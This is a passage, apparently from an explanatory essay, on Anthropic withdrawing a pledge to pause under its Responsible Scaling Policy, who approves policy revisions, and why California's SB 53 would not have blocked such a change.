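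The problem with the thresholds is a good reason to rewrite them. Competition is harder to accept as a reason for withdrawing the pledge, because a promise to pause matters mainly when pausing would hurt the company. Anthropic says it recognised from the start that it might not be able to put the later safeguards in place alone. Anthropic may be right that pausing alone would do little good, but people who relied on the pledge had reason to feel let down. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety promises were worth anything.

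Anthropic publicly explained the change and published the new text. Under the current policy, revisions don't need agreement from anyone outside the company. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose them, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

SB 53 would not have prevented the withdrawal even if the pledge had been in Anthropic's compliance framework. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it does not need the state's approval. Similarly, California could penalise a company for ignoring a promise to answer jailbreak reports within three days while that promise was in force, but the company could avoid future penalties by deleting the promise and explaining why.
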